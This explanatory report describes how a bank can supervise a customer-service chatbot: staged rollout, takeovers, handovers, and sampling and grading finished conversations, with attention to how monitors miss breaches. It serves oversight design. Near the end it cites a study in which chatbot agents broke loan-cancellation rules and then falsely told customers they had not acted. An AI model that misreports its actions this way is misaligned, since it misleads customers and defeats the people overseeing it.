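Having a person approve replies before they are sent would fit what Hong Kong's securities regulator expects for investment advice. *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, adds that firms should keep testing the model even while a person reviews its output. *SFC circular to licensed corporations on use of generative AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, says the regulator may be flexible about review before sending.

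Sometimes the chatbot needs only one fact or decision from a person. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI, includes a "whisper", in which the chatbot asks an employee one multiple-choice question and a default applies if nobody responds in time. In the protocol's example, a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one.

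In that case the chatbot could just ask the customer. A whisper is more useful for something the customer can't decide, such as whether the bank will waive a $15 late fee. The options might be to waive it, refuse or take over the conversation. The default has to be harmless, so after two minutes without an answer the chatbot would register the request and tell the customer when the bank will decide, without waiving the fee.

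### A staged launch

Approving every reply is a sensible way for a bank to begin, though few would want to do it forever. In a survey by the HKMA (2024), Hong Kong's banking regulator, 39% of institutions had adopted generative AI or planned to. Their use of it with customers was at an early stage and mostly confined to tasks such as drafting replies. In its August 2024 circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the HKMA expects banks to define clearly what a customer-facing application is for, so that it doesn't stray into other areas. Before launch, a bank can set criteria for ending the early stage of human control, so that it doesn't continue indefinitely.

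A bank can test a chatbot on simulated conversations before customers use it. HSBC (2025) did this in a programme run with the regulator and announced that the chatbot could handle interactions without passing them to staff. The announcement gives no error rates, and simulated customers may be easier to satisfy than real ones.

Airbnb first tested its new chatbot on real requests while customers saw only the old chatbot's replies. In addition, 28 people reviewed 1,173 of the new chatbot's conversations. One development version passed the tests for correctness and for sticking to its sources but failed a separate risk test, so the company did not widen its use. Airbnb then moved to a live test, which had reached 5% of traffic when Zhao and colleagues measured it, and expanded by region and language while keeping the old chatbot as a fallback.

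Airbnb did not have employees approve each reply along the way. A bank has more reason to do this, because some of its mistakes cost customers money that nobody can recover. The example bank could use four stages.

| Stage | Customers | What reviewers do | Move forward when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | None | Read simulated and replayed conversations | The chatbot handles every scripted Tier 1 case safely |
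| Approval | 3% | Approve every reply | Drafts for 3,000 conversations contain serious breaches in no more than eight |
| Live supervision | 3%, then 20% | Watch conversations and take over | Reading afterwards finds no higher rate of serious breaches, and takeovers happen within the promised time |
| After-the-fact review | All | Read finished conversations according to tier | Final stage; Tier 1 stays under approval or immediate takeover |

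The limit of eight serious breaches in 3,000 conversations allows for chance variation. A chatbot that committed a serious breach in one conversation out of 200 would average 15 in 3,000 and have only about a 4% chance of staying within the limit. At the example bank's rate of one in 500, a chatbot would average six and have about an 85% chance of passing, but it would almost never meet a limit of zero. Collecting 3,000 conversations from 3% of the bank's customers takes a month.

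This test depends on reviewers noticing the breaches. If they approve drafts without reading them, the chatbot will appear to have made none. A second person should therefore reread some of the approved conversations before the bank moves on. The average can also look good when the chatbot handles one topic badly, since 3,000 conversations may include only a handful of insurance claims. The bank can keep requiring approval for replies about claims while it lets the chatbot answer questions about fees on its own.

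Airbnb's published criteria show why a bank needs a separate limit for serious breaches. The company required at least 90% of answers to be correct, at most 1% to be bad, and 90% of replies to arrive within ten seconds. At the example bank, which sends 700,000 replies a month, a 1% limit would allow 7,000 bad ones. The bank might tolerate that many clumsy explanations of opening hours, but not that many missed disputes.

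The bank should also decide in advance what would make it go back a stage:

- If it changes the model or the chatbot's instructions, it repeats the rehearsal and a shorter period of approval.
- If reviewers find two serious breaches of the same kind within a week, that topic returns to approval until the bank has fixed the cause.
- If too few reviewers are on duty, the chatbot stops answering Tier 1 questions and offers a call instead.

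Rolling back to an earlier version is less disruptive if the bank can do it for one part of the system. Airbnb keeps separate logs for the model that chooses actions, the model that writes replies and the final checks, so engineers can roll back the faulty part and leave the others running.

### What the reviewer sees during live supervision

A reviewer can't follow dozens of conversations equally closely, so the screen should list the riskiest first. It can show each conversation's topic and tier, the reason for any flag, the customer's latest message and any action the chatbot is about to take. When the reviewer opens a conversation, the full transcript should appear next to the customer's records.

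The layout that Vedadi and colleagues developed with ten physicians is a useful model. It shows the original transcript on the left, a structured summary in the middle and the proposed message on the right. Underneath, the physician chooses whether to send the message or follow up. The physician can edit the summary and the message but not the transcript. A bank should lock the transcript too, because it may later have to prove what the chatbot told the customer.

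The screen also needs a hold button that stops the chatbot's next reply and any pending action while the reviewer reads, and tells the customer there will be a short pause. Without it, the chatbot might raise a customer's transfer limit while a reviewer who suspects a scam is still reading.

### What triggers a takeover

The simplest reason to hand a conversation to a person is that the customer asks for one, and the chatbot should not argue. For customers in California, the 15-minute standard then applies. Fixed rules about topics can catch customers who don't ask. Airbnb uses separate models to detect safety-sensitive messages and sends these to people regardless of the main chatbot's output. It set the detector to miss fewer real cases, even though this causes more false alarms. The same choice makes sense for scams and threats of self-harm.

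Alibaba's live supervision software, which is separate from its drafting tool, checks for signs of frustration in the customer's language and for requests that have moved beyond what the chatbot can handle. A reviewer can also take over before any software flags a problem.

Under CHAP, the chatbot can also decline to answer and record a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. If it often declines questions on one topic, the bank's documents may have a gap there.

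A bank shouldn't rely on this alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested when eight language models would act on their own prediction and when they would pass the decision to a person. The tasks included predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. The researchers start from a simple rule. If passing on a decision costs *c*<sub>ℓ</sub> and acting wrongly costs *c*<sub>w</sub>, the model should pass it on whenever its chance of being right is below

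τ* = 1 − *c*<sub>ℓ</sub> / *c*<sub>w</sub>

At the example bank, an hour of review costs $50, so taking over an 8-minute conversation costs about $6.67. If a wrong answer does $50 of harm, the chatbot should hand the conversation to a reviewer whenever its answer is less than about 87% likely to be right. If the harm is $500, the threshold rises to about 99%.

The models had no common threshold for handing over decisions. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Size and model family did not predict how cautious a model would be. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested, so even with a correct threshold they would often have acted when they should have handed over.

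Instructions helped somewhat. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as passing the decision on, and let it reason for longer, the share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. But they had also told the model how accurate a simple prediction would be in each case, a figure a bank's chatbot seldom has. The study didn't include today's strongest models, which may judge their own accuracy better. Still, a bank that replaces its model should expect the number of takeovers to change, perhaps sharply, and should measure the change before launch.

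### Handing over the conversation

A takeover should first stop the chatbot, so that it can't write to the customer or complete a payment while the reviewer catches up. One named employee then accepts the conversation. Until someone does, the software should keep offering it to other reviewers, because a customer transferred to an unattended queue has nobody to help them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists what an AI system should pass on. For the customer who asks for a higher transfer limit because "your fraud team told me to move my money", the handover might contain:

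- **Original request:** the customer's own words, not a paraphrase such as "limit increase".
- **Progress so far:** the chatbot has confirmed the login and has not changed the limit.
- **Reason for the handover:** the message matches a known scam.
- **Current state:** a request for $20,000 is on hold, and the customer has made no transfer today.
- **Suggested next step:** call the customer on the number in the bank's records.

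The handbook recommends labelling the last item as a suggestion. The reviewer should also be able to open the full transcript, because the chatbot may have misunderstood the customer and repeated the error in its summary. Airbnb found that a short handover can leave out too much, although in its case one model was passing work to another. When the engineers passed on only the passages that the reply would cite, the second model lacked the information explaining why an action was unavailable.

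When a conversation runs past the end of a reviewer's shift, the reviewer should record the next step and anything blocking it, and a colleague should explicitly accept the case. Otherwise, a customer may not get a promised call because the only person who knew about it has gone home.

### What the customer is told

Customers should always know whether they are dealing with software or a person. The HKMA expects banks to disclose their use of generative AI and explain its purpose and limits. According to Debevoise, Hong Kong's securities regulator says that firms using AI for high-risk purposes such as investment advice should tell users at every interaction that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be inaccurate.

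Pre-send approval makes it harder to explain to customers whether a person or a chatbot is answering them. If an employee approves a chatbot's draft, both "You are chatting with Maria" and "This answer is automated" are misleading. The bank could say, "Our AI assistant drafted this reply and an employee checked it."

When a person takes over, a short introduction can save the customer from repeating everything: "I'm Maria, and I work for the bank. I've read your conversation and can see that you were charged twice." If nobody is free, the customer should get an honest estimate of the wait and the option of a call.

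A reviewer also has to correct anything false that the chatbot has already said. The correction needs to mention the mistake, because a customer who is given only the right answer may not notice that it has changed. For example, the reviewer could write, "The assistant told you there was no fee for card payments abroad. That was wrong, and the fee is 3%."

Messages about suspected fraud need more care. A customer who may be talking to a scammer needs a plain warning. But if the person in the chat may be the thief, the message should only explain that the bank needs to speak to the account holder, without revealing which detail raised suspicion.

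### The Alibaba takeover experiment

The best evidence on live supervision comes from a second Alibaba trial, run on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 customer service workers.

For the first two weeks of August, people handled every chat. Alibaba then gave 302 randomly chosen workers a language-model chatbot that could resolve certain standard problems on its own. These workers watched the chatbot's conversations and took over when necessary, while also serving other customers themselves. The remaining 345 workers continued without it. Wang and colleagues compared how results changed in each group, which removes pre-existing differences between workers.

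Only 5.8% of all chats were simple enough for the chatbot. Among these, access to the chatbot shortened chats by about 15% but lowered customer ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The main analysis showed no clear change in how often customers returned with the same problem within seven days. An alternative analysis by hour instead of by day showed an increase of 2.5 percentage points, so the chatbot may not have solved problems as well as people did.

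Workers with the chatbot did slightly better on the chats they still handled alone, which became about 2% shorter and were rated 0.091 points higher. They switched away from these customers less often, probably because the chatbot had taken over some of their work. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contact.

The researchers also compared each of 11,069 chats that the chatbot ran under human supervision with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start. The table converts their duration estimates from a logarithmic scale into percentages.

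| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated for a technical reason | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated because of the customer's emotion | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker took over on their own initiative | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
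| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

Nearly two-thirds of these chats ended up with a person, even though Alibaba had selected the topics for being easy to automate. When the chatbot reached the limit of its abilities, workers could rescue the conversation, though this took some extra time. Customers who were already upset were much harder to win back.

A low escalation rate does not show that a chatbot is serving customers well. The chats without escalation, in which neither the software nor the workers stepped in, were much faster, and customers came back no more often, but ratings fell almost as far as they did after emotional escalations. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way the chatbot communicated.

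Workers also seemed to try less hard after emotional escalations. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of takeover. They asked fewer useful questions, offered poorer solutions and were less likely to take the initiative, although they showed about as much empathy. A language model scored these qualities, and its scores agreed well with those of two research assistants on a sample.

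The researchers suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they could no longer satisfy. Emotional escalations tended to come later in the chat than interventions that workers made on their own initiative. But angry customers may also leave sooner, which would reduce the number of messages even if workers tried just as hard. Pay may also have played a part, because Alibaba's workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, while their pay for the chatbot's chats, according to the study, depended only on volume.

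### Why the results for each kind of escalation are less certain

Random assignment makes the overall comparison trustworthy, but not the four rows of the table. A chat that a person handles from the start never escalates from a chatbot, so nobody can know which of those chats would have escalated if the chatbot had handled them.

Wang and colleagues therefore used matching. They recorded twelve characteristics of each chat, customer and worker, including the type of problem, how long the customer had used the platform, and how upset and urgent the first message sounded. From these they estimated a propensity score, the probability that a chat with those characteristics belonged to the chatbot group. They paired 11,069 of the 11,507 chatbot chats with the most similar human chat, and the pairs were closely alike on the characteristics measured.

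Matching can only balance what the researchers measured at the start. A chat is in the emotional group because the customer became upset later, whereas its matched partner began in much the same way but may have gone smoothly. The difference of 0.928 points therefore combines the effect of the chatbot and the late takeover with the effect of selecting customers who had become unhappy, some of whom might have been just as unhappy with a person.

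In chats without escalation, this bias probably runs in the opposite direction. Nothing alarming happened in these chats, so their ratings should have been higher than average. Their ratings still fell by 0.858 points, which makes it more likely that the chatbot itself put customers off. However, the ratings are weak evidence in every group because only about one customer in six left one.

The comparison between early and late takeovers has the same weakness. Alibaba didn't assign them at random. Workers chose when to step in, and they may have chosen customers who were easier to help. Earlier takeovers would plausibly save more conversations, but the experiment can't show how many more.

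A bank should also be careful about applying the numbers to its own customers. The chatbot dates from 2024, and current models would probably need technical help less often. The workers were remote gig workers, paid largely per chat, who handled orders, payments and promotions on a shopping site. Most importantly, the trial measured speed, satisfaction and repeat contact, but not whether the chatbot or the workers obeyed the law. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute, because a customer may rate a chatbot highly for falsely promising a refund or mark down a reviewer for correctly refusing to raise a transfer limit.

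### Dedicated reviewers or mixed roles

A bank can assign chatbot monitoring to a dedicated team or to employees who also serve customers. Wang and colleagues see advantages in both. Dedicated reviewers may notice trouble sooner and be more willing to step in. But they may gradually lose touch with customers' ordinary problems, and they would deal mostly with people the chatbot had already annoyed. Employees in mixed roles keep their skills and may give more attention to the customers they serve themselves, but they can be busy elsewhere when a conversation starts to go wrong.

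The experiment tested only mixed roles, so its gains on human-handled chats are evidence for that arrangement, while the benefits of dedicated reviewers are still a hypothesis. The gains were small, though, and a bank may care more about stopping a scam than about raising ratings by a tenth of a point.

At the example bank, dedicated reviewers should handle Tier 1 approvals and takeovers, because a customer who is about to send money to a thief can't wait for an employee to finish with someone else. Staff who also serve customers can take over when the only problem is that the chatbot can't answer a question. Rotating people between the two roles every few weeks would limit the loss of skills and the strain of dealing with upset customers.

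The bank's best customer service staff may not make the best dedicated reviewers. In Alibaba's drafting trial, the top performers were the ones whose service deteriorated. Reviewers' pay should reward careful takeovers, or they will have a reason to close difficult conversations quickly.

During the launch, the bank could also test whether dedicated reviewers or staff in mixed roles handle takeovers better. It could randomly assign half of the takeovers in Tiers 2 and 3 to each group, then compare how soon each group stepped in and how many breaches remained uncorrected when the conversation ended.

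## Choosing which finished conversations to read

Most chatbot conversations end before any reviewer has seen them. Reading every conversation would take the example bank 5,000 hours a month, so it has to choose which ones to review. Reviewers can read conversations that software flags as likely to contain a breach, or a random sample.

Reviewers find many more breaches per hour when they read conversations flagged by software than when they read a random sample. However, a bank that reads only flagged conversations can't tell how many breaches the software missed. It also needs to read a random sample to estimate that number.

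Reviewers still read every Tier 2 conversation, whether or not the software flags it. For simplicity, most of the calculations below leave this out and use a single pool of all the month's conversations.

### How call centres choose calls

Vonage, which sells call-centre software, considers it acceptable to check 1% to 4% of human staff's calls. For many centres, that means four to eight calls per worker a month. *LogiDebrief* (2025) reports that staff at one US emergency call centre reviewed 3.32% of calls, at an average of 11.5 minutes each.

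Call centres don't always choose calls for review at random. COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022), a survey by a company that sets standards for contact centres, found that 63% of executives said their centres chose calls at random, while 25% said the assessor chose. An assessor may prefer short calls, or calls by a colleague who is already in trouble, so the results can't show how the centre performs overall. COPC's standard requires an unbiased method.

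A manager needs only a few calls a month to coach one worker. But a bank that treated its chatbot as one worker, and read only eight of its 100,000 conversations, would learn almost nothing.

Two call-centre practices are still useful. In COPC's survey, 67% of executives said they monitored new workers more often than experienced ones. A bank should likewise read more conversations after it changes the chatbot's model. COPC's standard requires centres to check each worker on every type of transaction at least once a quarter. Under the same rule, a bank would read at least some conversations about insurance claims every quarter.

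### Keywords, classifiers and language models

The simplest way to flag conversations is to search for keywords. Mazza and Levi say that keyword lists are nearly free to run and give the same results every time, but miss any wording that isn't on the list. A search for "guarantee" near "refund" finds "I guarantee you'll get a refund" but misses "You'll have the money by Friday". It also flags "I can't guarantee a refund", which is what the chatbot should say.

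A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples. It can detect a promise even when the wording differs from those examples, and it is fast and cheap enough to run on every conversation. Classifiers work well on one narrow question, such as whether the chatbot recommended an investment, but they become less accurate when a rule combines several conditions and exceptions.

The third method is to give a large language model the bank's policy and the transcript, and ask it whether the chatbot complied. Such a model is often called a judge, but "grader" avoids confusion with court judges. A grader can apply complicated rules, and the bank can add a new rule by changing the instructions. However, this is the most expensive and least consistent of the three methods.

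Mazza and Levi measured this inconsistency by running each model five times on the same cases, in which it had to identify which items on a financial dashboard a user meant. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in 37% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26%. The rate was 5% to 7% for two other models that answered only narrow questions, with ordinary code combining their answers. An answer could include several items, so it had more ways to change than a yes-or-no verdict. Still, a bank should expect some borderline conversations to be flagged on one run and not on the next.

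Fixed rules are worth running alongside a grader. Yu and colleagues used both to check simulated customer service in six industries, with rules covering such things as the order of steps and the chatbot's permissions. In 466 runs, the chatbot reached the right result in a way that failed at least one check. Only the grader rejected 329 of these runs, only the rules rejected 38, and both rejected the other 99. Without the grader, the rules would therefore have missed 71% of the failures, and without the rules, the grader would have missed 8%.

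### Testing a grader against expert labels

A bank that uses a grader to supervise its chatbot also has to supervise the grader. FINRA suggests that brokers who rely on generative AI for supervision consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in their procedures.

The usual test is to have experts label a set of conversations with the scoring sheet, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then compare the two. The bank should calculate two figures:

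- Recall is the share of real breaches that the grader flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean conversations that it wrongly flags.

Overall accuracy is misleading when breaches are rare. A grader that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8% of the example bank's conversations.

Airbnb tests each grader against labels settled by experts before using it. Zhao and colleagues report that the grader that checks whether a reply solves the customer's problem had an AUC of 0.84, against a human baseline of 0.75. AUC is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen good reply above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high AUC is encouraging, but a bank can't tell from it how many breaches the grader will catch at its chosen threshold.

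Graders agree with people more often on facts than on tone. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which tested a chatbot that sorts customers' cases and sends them to the right team, found 76% to 92% agreement on objective criteria but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy. A bank can reasonably use a grader to check whether the chatbot registered a complaint, but it should be more cautious about using one to judge whether the chatbot treated a grieving customer kindly.

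The most relevant accuracy figures come from Yang and colleagues, who planted breaches in simulated contact-centre conversations. The table shows their results for 122 insurance conversations.

| Grader | Breaches caught | Clean replies judged correctly | Conversations with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 86% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 92% | 30% |
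| Qwen3-8B, a small model | 32% | 49% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 87% | 89% | 39% |

The small model improved a lot after training on 1,400 examples from simulated airline conversations. A bank might therefore get good results from a cheap model trained on its own rules.

These percentages will not carry over directly to a bank. Yang and colleagues chose breaches that a language model had missed, which makes the test harder than ordinary work. They also counted a clean reply as misjudged if the grader correctly found no breach but named the wrong rule. But the insurance conversations contained 3.4 breaches on average, so a grader had several chances to flag each conversation. Newer models may also do better.

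Small error rates on single replies add up over a conversation. A clean conversation at the example bank has about seven replies, and one false alarm is enough to flag it. To keep the false-positive rate for conversations at 3%, the grader can wrongly flag only about 0.4% of clean replies, assuming its mistakes are independent.

The set of labelled conversations needs to be fairly large. If a grader catches 80 of 100 known breaches, its actual recall could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. If it wrongly flags 30 of 1,000 clean conversations, its actual false-positive rate could be between 2.1% and 4.3%.

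The example bank would have to read about 50,000 random transcripts to find 100 real breaches. It can instead use breaches from customer complaints and past reviews, and write some examples itself. It shouldn't rely mainly on breaches that an earlier grader flagged, because software finds those easily and the new grader's recall would look too high.

The bank should also keep the test conversations separate from those it used to improve the grader's instructions, and repeat the test when it changes the grader. When Yu and colleagues replaced their grader with another model, the overall verdict changed on about 8% of 720 conversations, even though the fixed rules stayed the same.

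### What flags catch at the example bank

Suppose the example bank's grader has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The table shows what the grader would flag in a month.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious breach | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No serious breach | 2,994 | 96,806 | 99,800 |
| Total | 3,154 | 96,846 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that really contain a breach, is 160 out of 3,154, or 5.1%. Reviewers will therefore find nothing seriously wrong in about 19 of every 20 flagged conversations. The same number of randomly chosen transcripts would contain about six breaches.

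Precision is low because clean conversations outnumber breaches by 499 to one, so even a small false-positive rate produces thousands of false alarms. Raising recall from 80% to 90% would increase precision only to 5.7%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 9.7%. Medical tests for rare diseases have the same problem. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a disease that affects one person in 250,000 and a test that detects every case. If the test gives a false positive for one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

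A grader's precision in a published test may therefore be a poor predictor of its precision at a bank. Yu and colleagues compared their grader with one expert on 120 conversations. The grader was right about 95.4% of the failures it reported, and it caught 89.2% of all failures. But 93 of the 120 conversations contained a failure. The grader wrongly failed four of the other 27, a false-positive rate of about 15%.

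If the grader had the same recall and false-positive rate at the example bank, it would flag nearly 15,000 conversations a month, and only about 1.2% of these would contain a serious breach. Four mistakes out of 27 is weak evidence, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 32%. The researchers had also used the test conversations to refine the grader, so it might do worse on new ones.

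### Moving the threshold

Many graders and classifiers can score each conversation instead of answering yes or no. The bank then flags every conversation that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more breaches but also lengthens the review queue. The second row below repeats the example bank's figures, and the other rows show plausible values for the same grader at different thresholds.

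| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Conversations flagged | Breaches missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 1,118 | 80 | 10.7% |
| Medium | 80% | 3% | 3,154 | 40 | 5.1% |
| Low | 90% | 8% | 8,164 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Very low | 95% | 15% | 15,160 | 10 | 1.3% |

Each time reviewers lower the threshold, the transcripts they add are less likely to contain a breach. Going from the high to the medium threshold adds 2,036 transcripts and 40 breaches, or one breach for every 51 extra transcripts. The next step adds one for every 250, and the last adds one for every 700. Since a randomly chosen transcript has a one in 500 chance of containing a serious breach, reviewers who took the last step would do better to choose those extra transcripts at random.

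The best threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed cases each cause. When Airbnb redesigned how its chatbot chooses which booking to show a customer, precision rose from 8.3% to 89.1% while recall fell from 75.2% to 67.3%. The company accepted the lower recall because showing the wrong booking misleads the customer. A bank that flags conversations for people to check should usually accept lower precision for higher recall, because a false alarm takes three minutes to review and a missed breach may cost a customer hundreds of dollars. But even the medium threshold flags more conversations than one reviewer can read in a month.

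A second grader can shorten the queue. Suppose it checks only the 3,154 flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the real breaches, and wrongly keeps 10% of the clean conversations. Reviewers would then have 443 transcripts to read, 144 of which would contain a breach. However, the second grader would miss 16 breaches that the first grader had caught. It will help less if it wrongly flags the same clean conversations as the first.

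### Estimating how many breaches the flags miss

It might seem that the bank could calculate the number of breaches from the number of flags. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a method that measures a grader's recall and false-positive rate on a small set of human-labelled examples and then corrects for them. In its simplest form, the correction is:

breach rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

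At the example bank this gives (3.154% − 3%) / (80% − 3%), or 0.2%, which is correct. However, the bank has to know the false-positive rate almost exactly. If it believed the rate was 3.1%, it would estimate 70 breaches a month, and at 2.9% it would estimate about 330. The bank can't measure the rate that precisely by labelling 1,000 clean conversations. The correction is useful for common faults, such as an unclear explanation in one reply out of ten, but not for rare breaches.

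The bank therefore needs people to read a random sample of the conversations that the grader did not flag. With 40 breaches among those 96,846 conversations, a sample of 2,000 will contain 0.8 breaches on average, and there is about a 44% chance that it will contain none.

An empty sample doesn't mean that the grader missed nothing, but it does limit how many breaches there are likely to be. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations contain a breach, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

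(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it for side effects that nobody experienced during a trial.

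If reviewers find no breaches in a sample of 2,000, the limit is 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%. For 96,846 conversations, that is about 145 missed breaches. If the grader had missed more than that, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been less than 5%. If reviewers find one breach, the limit rises to about 230.

This limit is loose. The bank knows of 160 breaches from the flagged conversations, so if it missed as many as 145 others, the grader's recall would be only 52%. Even with no breaches found in the sample, the grader could be catching anywhere from just over half of all breaches to nearly all of them.

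Lawyers use the same kind of sample, called an elusion test, when software selects documents for a lawsuit. The law firm Hunton describes a US case where the court found such a test reasonable and proportional. But the method works better for lawyers, because relevant documents are usually much more common than serious breaches. In an example from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, a search finds 4,000 relevant documents and leaves 100,000 unselected. A sample of 1,078 unselected documents contains three relevant ones, so the search probably missed between 60 and 810 but still found between 83% and 99% of all relevant documents.

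The bank can narrow its estimate by combining several months. In a year, reviewers would read 24,000 unflagged conversations and find about ten breaches, from which the bank could estimate that the grader misses about 40 breaches a month, with a plausible range of 19 to 74. This works only if the chatbot and the grader stay much the same all year, which is unlikely because firms often replace their models.

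The bank should also reread some of the flagged conversations that a reviewer has cleared, because a breach that the reviewer overlooked counts as a miss, just like one that the grader never flagged. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only unreviewed documents can overestimate recall. In a patent case described by the law firm Sidley, the elusion sample also included documents that one party's reviewers had read and judged irrelevant.

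### Sampling by tier

In a simple random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on balance questions. Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. The bank can then read a larger share of the riskier tiers, up to every conversation in Tier 2.

Suppose the bank is short of staff one month, can't read all of Tier 2, and has time for only 2,000 unflagged transcripts. It might divide them as follows.

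| Tier | Unflagged conversations | Transcripts read | Conversations each one represents | Breaches found | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 300 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 87,346 | 700 | about 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 96,846 | 2,000 | | 4 | 29 |

To estimate the total number of missed breaches, the bank multiplies the breaches found in each tier by the number of conversations each transcript in that tier represents, then adds the results. This gives 5 + 24 + 0, or 29. If the bank instead applied the overall rate of 4 in 2,000 to all the unflagged conversations, it would estimate 194, which is far too high because risky conversations make up a larger share of the sample than of all unflagged conversations.

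Reviewers found four breaches in this sample, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would contain fewer than one on average. The bank can correct those four cases and learn from them. But it knows less about Tier 3 than it would from a simple random sample. Reviewers found no breaches in the 700 Tier 3 transcripts they read, which puts the upper limit on that tier's breach rate at 0.43%, or about 374 breaches. A single breach among those 700 would have raised the estimate for the whole bank from 29 to 154.

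The bank should probably accept this drawback. Tier 3 is meant to contain only conversations in which little can go wrong, so a serious breach there often means that the software put the conversation in the wrong tier. But the bank should always sample some Tier 3 conversations, because otherwise nobody would discover those mistakes.

### New kinds of breach and other languages

Flags work best for breaches that the bank has already thought of. For example, a bank might launch a savings account that pays 5% only if the customer makes no withdrawals, and its chatbot might leave out the condition. Keyword lists and classifiers set up before the launch wouldn't cover this omission. A language model might catch it, but only if its copy of the policy includes the new terms. A reviewer reading a random sample is more likely to notice that something is wrong, particularly in the first weeks after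 the launch, when the bank should read more conversations about the new account.

Language can also affect a grader's verdict. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that automated graders can amplify language biases. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 language models on 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts, changing details that should not have affected the verdict, such as the worker's name, how formally they spoke, and whether they used a few words of Spanish. Between 5.4% and 13% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. Telling the models to be fair helped only slightly.

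Showing the grader information about past performance had the largest effect, up to 16.4%. A bank therefore shouldn't tell its grader how well the chatbot scored last month.

An overall sample provides little information about conversations in a language that few customers use. If 2% of the example bank's conversations are in Mandarin, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 40. If none of those 40 contains a breach, the upper limit on the breach rate for Mandarin conversations is still 7.5%. The bank should make each language a separate stratum, test the grader on labelled conversations in that language, and have someone who reads the language check the results. Translating everything into English first is cheaper, but a translation can lose the difference between "you may get a refund" and "you will get a refund".

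### Omissions and false denials

Graders sometimes overlook omissions. Yang and colleagues examined GPT-5's grading mistakes and found it too strict with clean replies and too lenient with real breaches. In healthcare conversations, it often overlooked a missing step, such as a request to upload a document. In airline conversations, it sometimes accepted replies in which the chatbot kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a person.

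A bank can find many omissions by comparing conversations with its own records. For example, a classifier can pick out conversations in which a customer seems to dispute a payment, and ordinary code can then list those for which the bank has no dispute on file. This comparison works even when the chatbot said nothing suspicious.

The records also matter because a chatbot may misreport what it did. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four language models as agents at a simulated bank, in 3,120 conversations governed by rules based on EU law. The agents broke a rule in 287 conversations. In 26% of those, two automated graders agreed that the agent had falsely told the customer it had not taken an action. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan agreement after the 14-day limit and then told the customer it was too late to cancel.

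Anyone who read only the messages would have seen a correct refusal. The 26% is approximate because the simulated customer in these cases always asked for an exception, which may have prompted the false denials. The four models were also of moderate size and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models might make fewer of these mistakes. Even so, a grader should receive the log of the chatbot's actions along with the transcript.

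Huyut also checked the graders by labelling, without seeing their verdicts, 50 conversations that at least one grader had flagged and 50 that neither had. Agreement on false denials was good, with a kappa of 0.81 for one grader and 0.92 for the other. A bank could copy this method, which includes unflagged conversations because checking only flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not misses.

### Graders that make the same mistakes as the chatbot

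If a bank uses the same language model for its chatbot and its grader, the grader may accept the chatbot's mistakes because it would have made them too. In one version of Huyut's experiment, a second copy of the agent's model had to approve each action and message. Overall, this reduced the share of conversations with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. But the agents handled loan cancellations correctly 67% of the time with or without the second copy. Huyut suggests that both copies probably made the same error in counting days.

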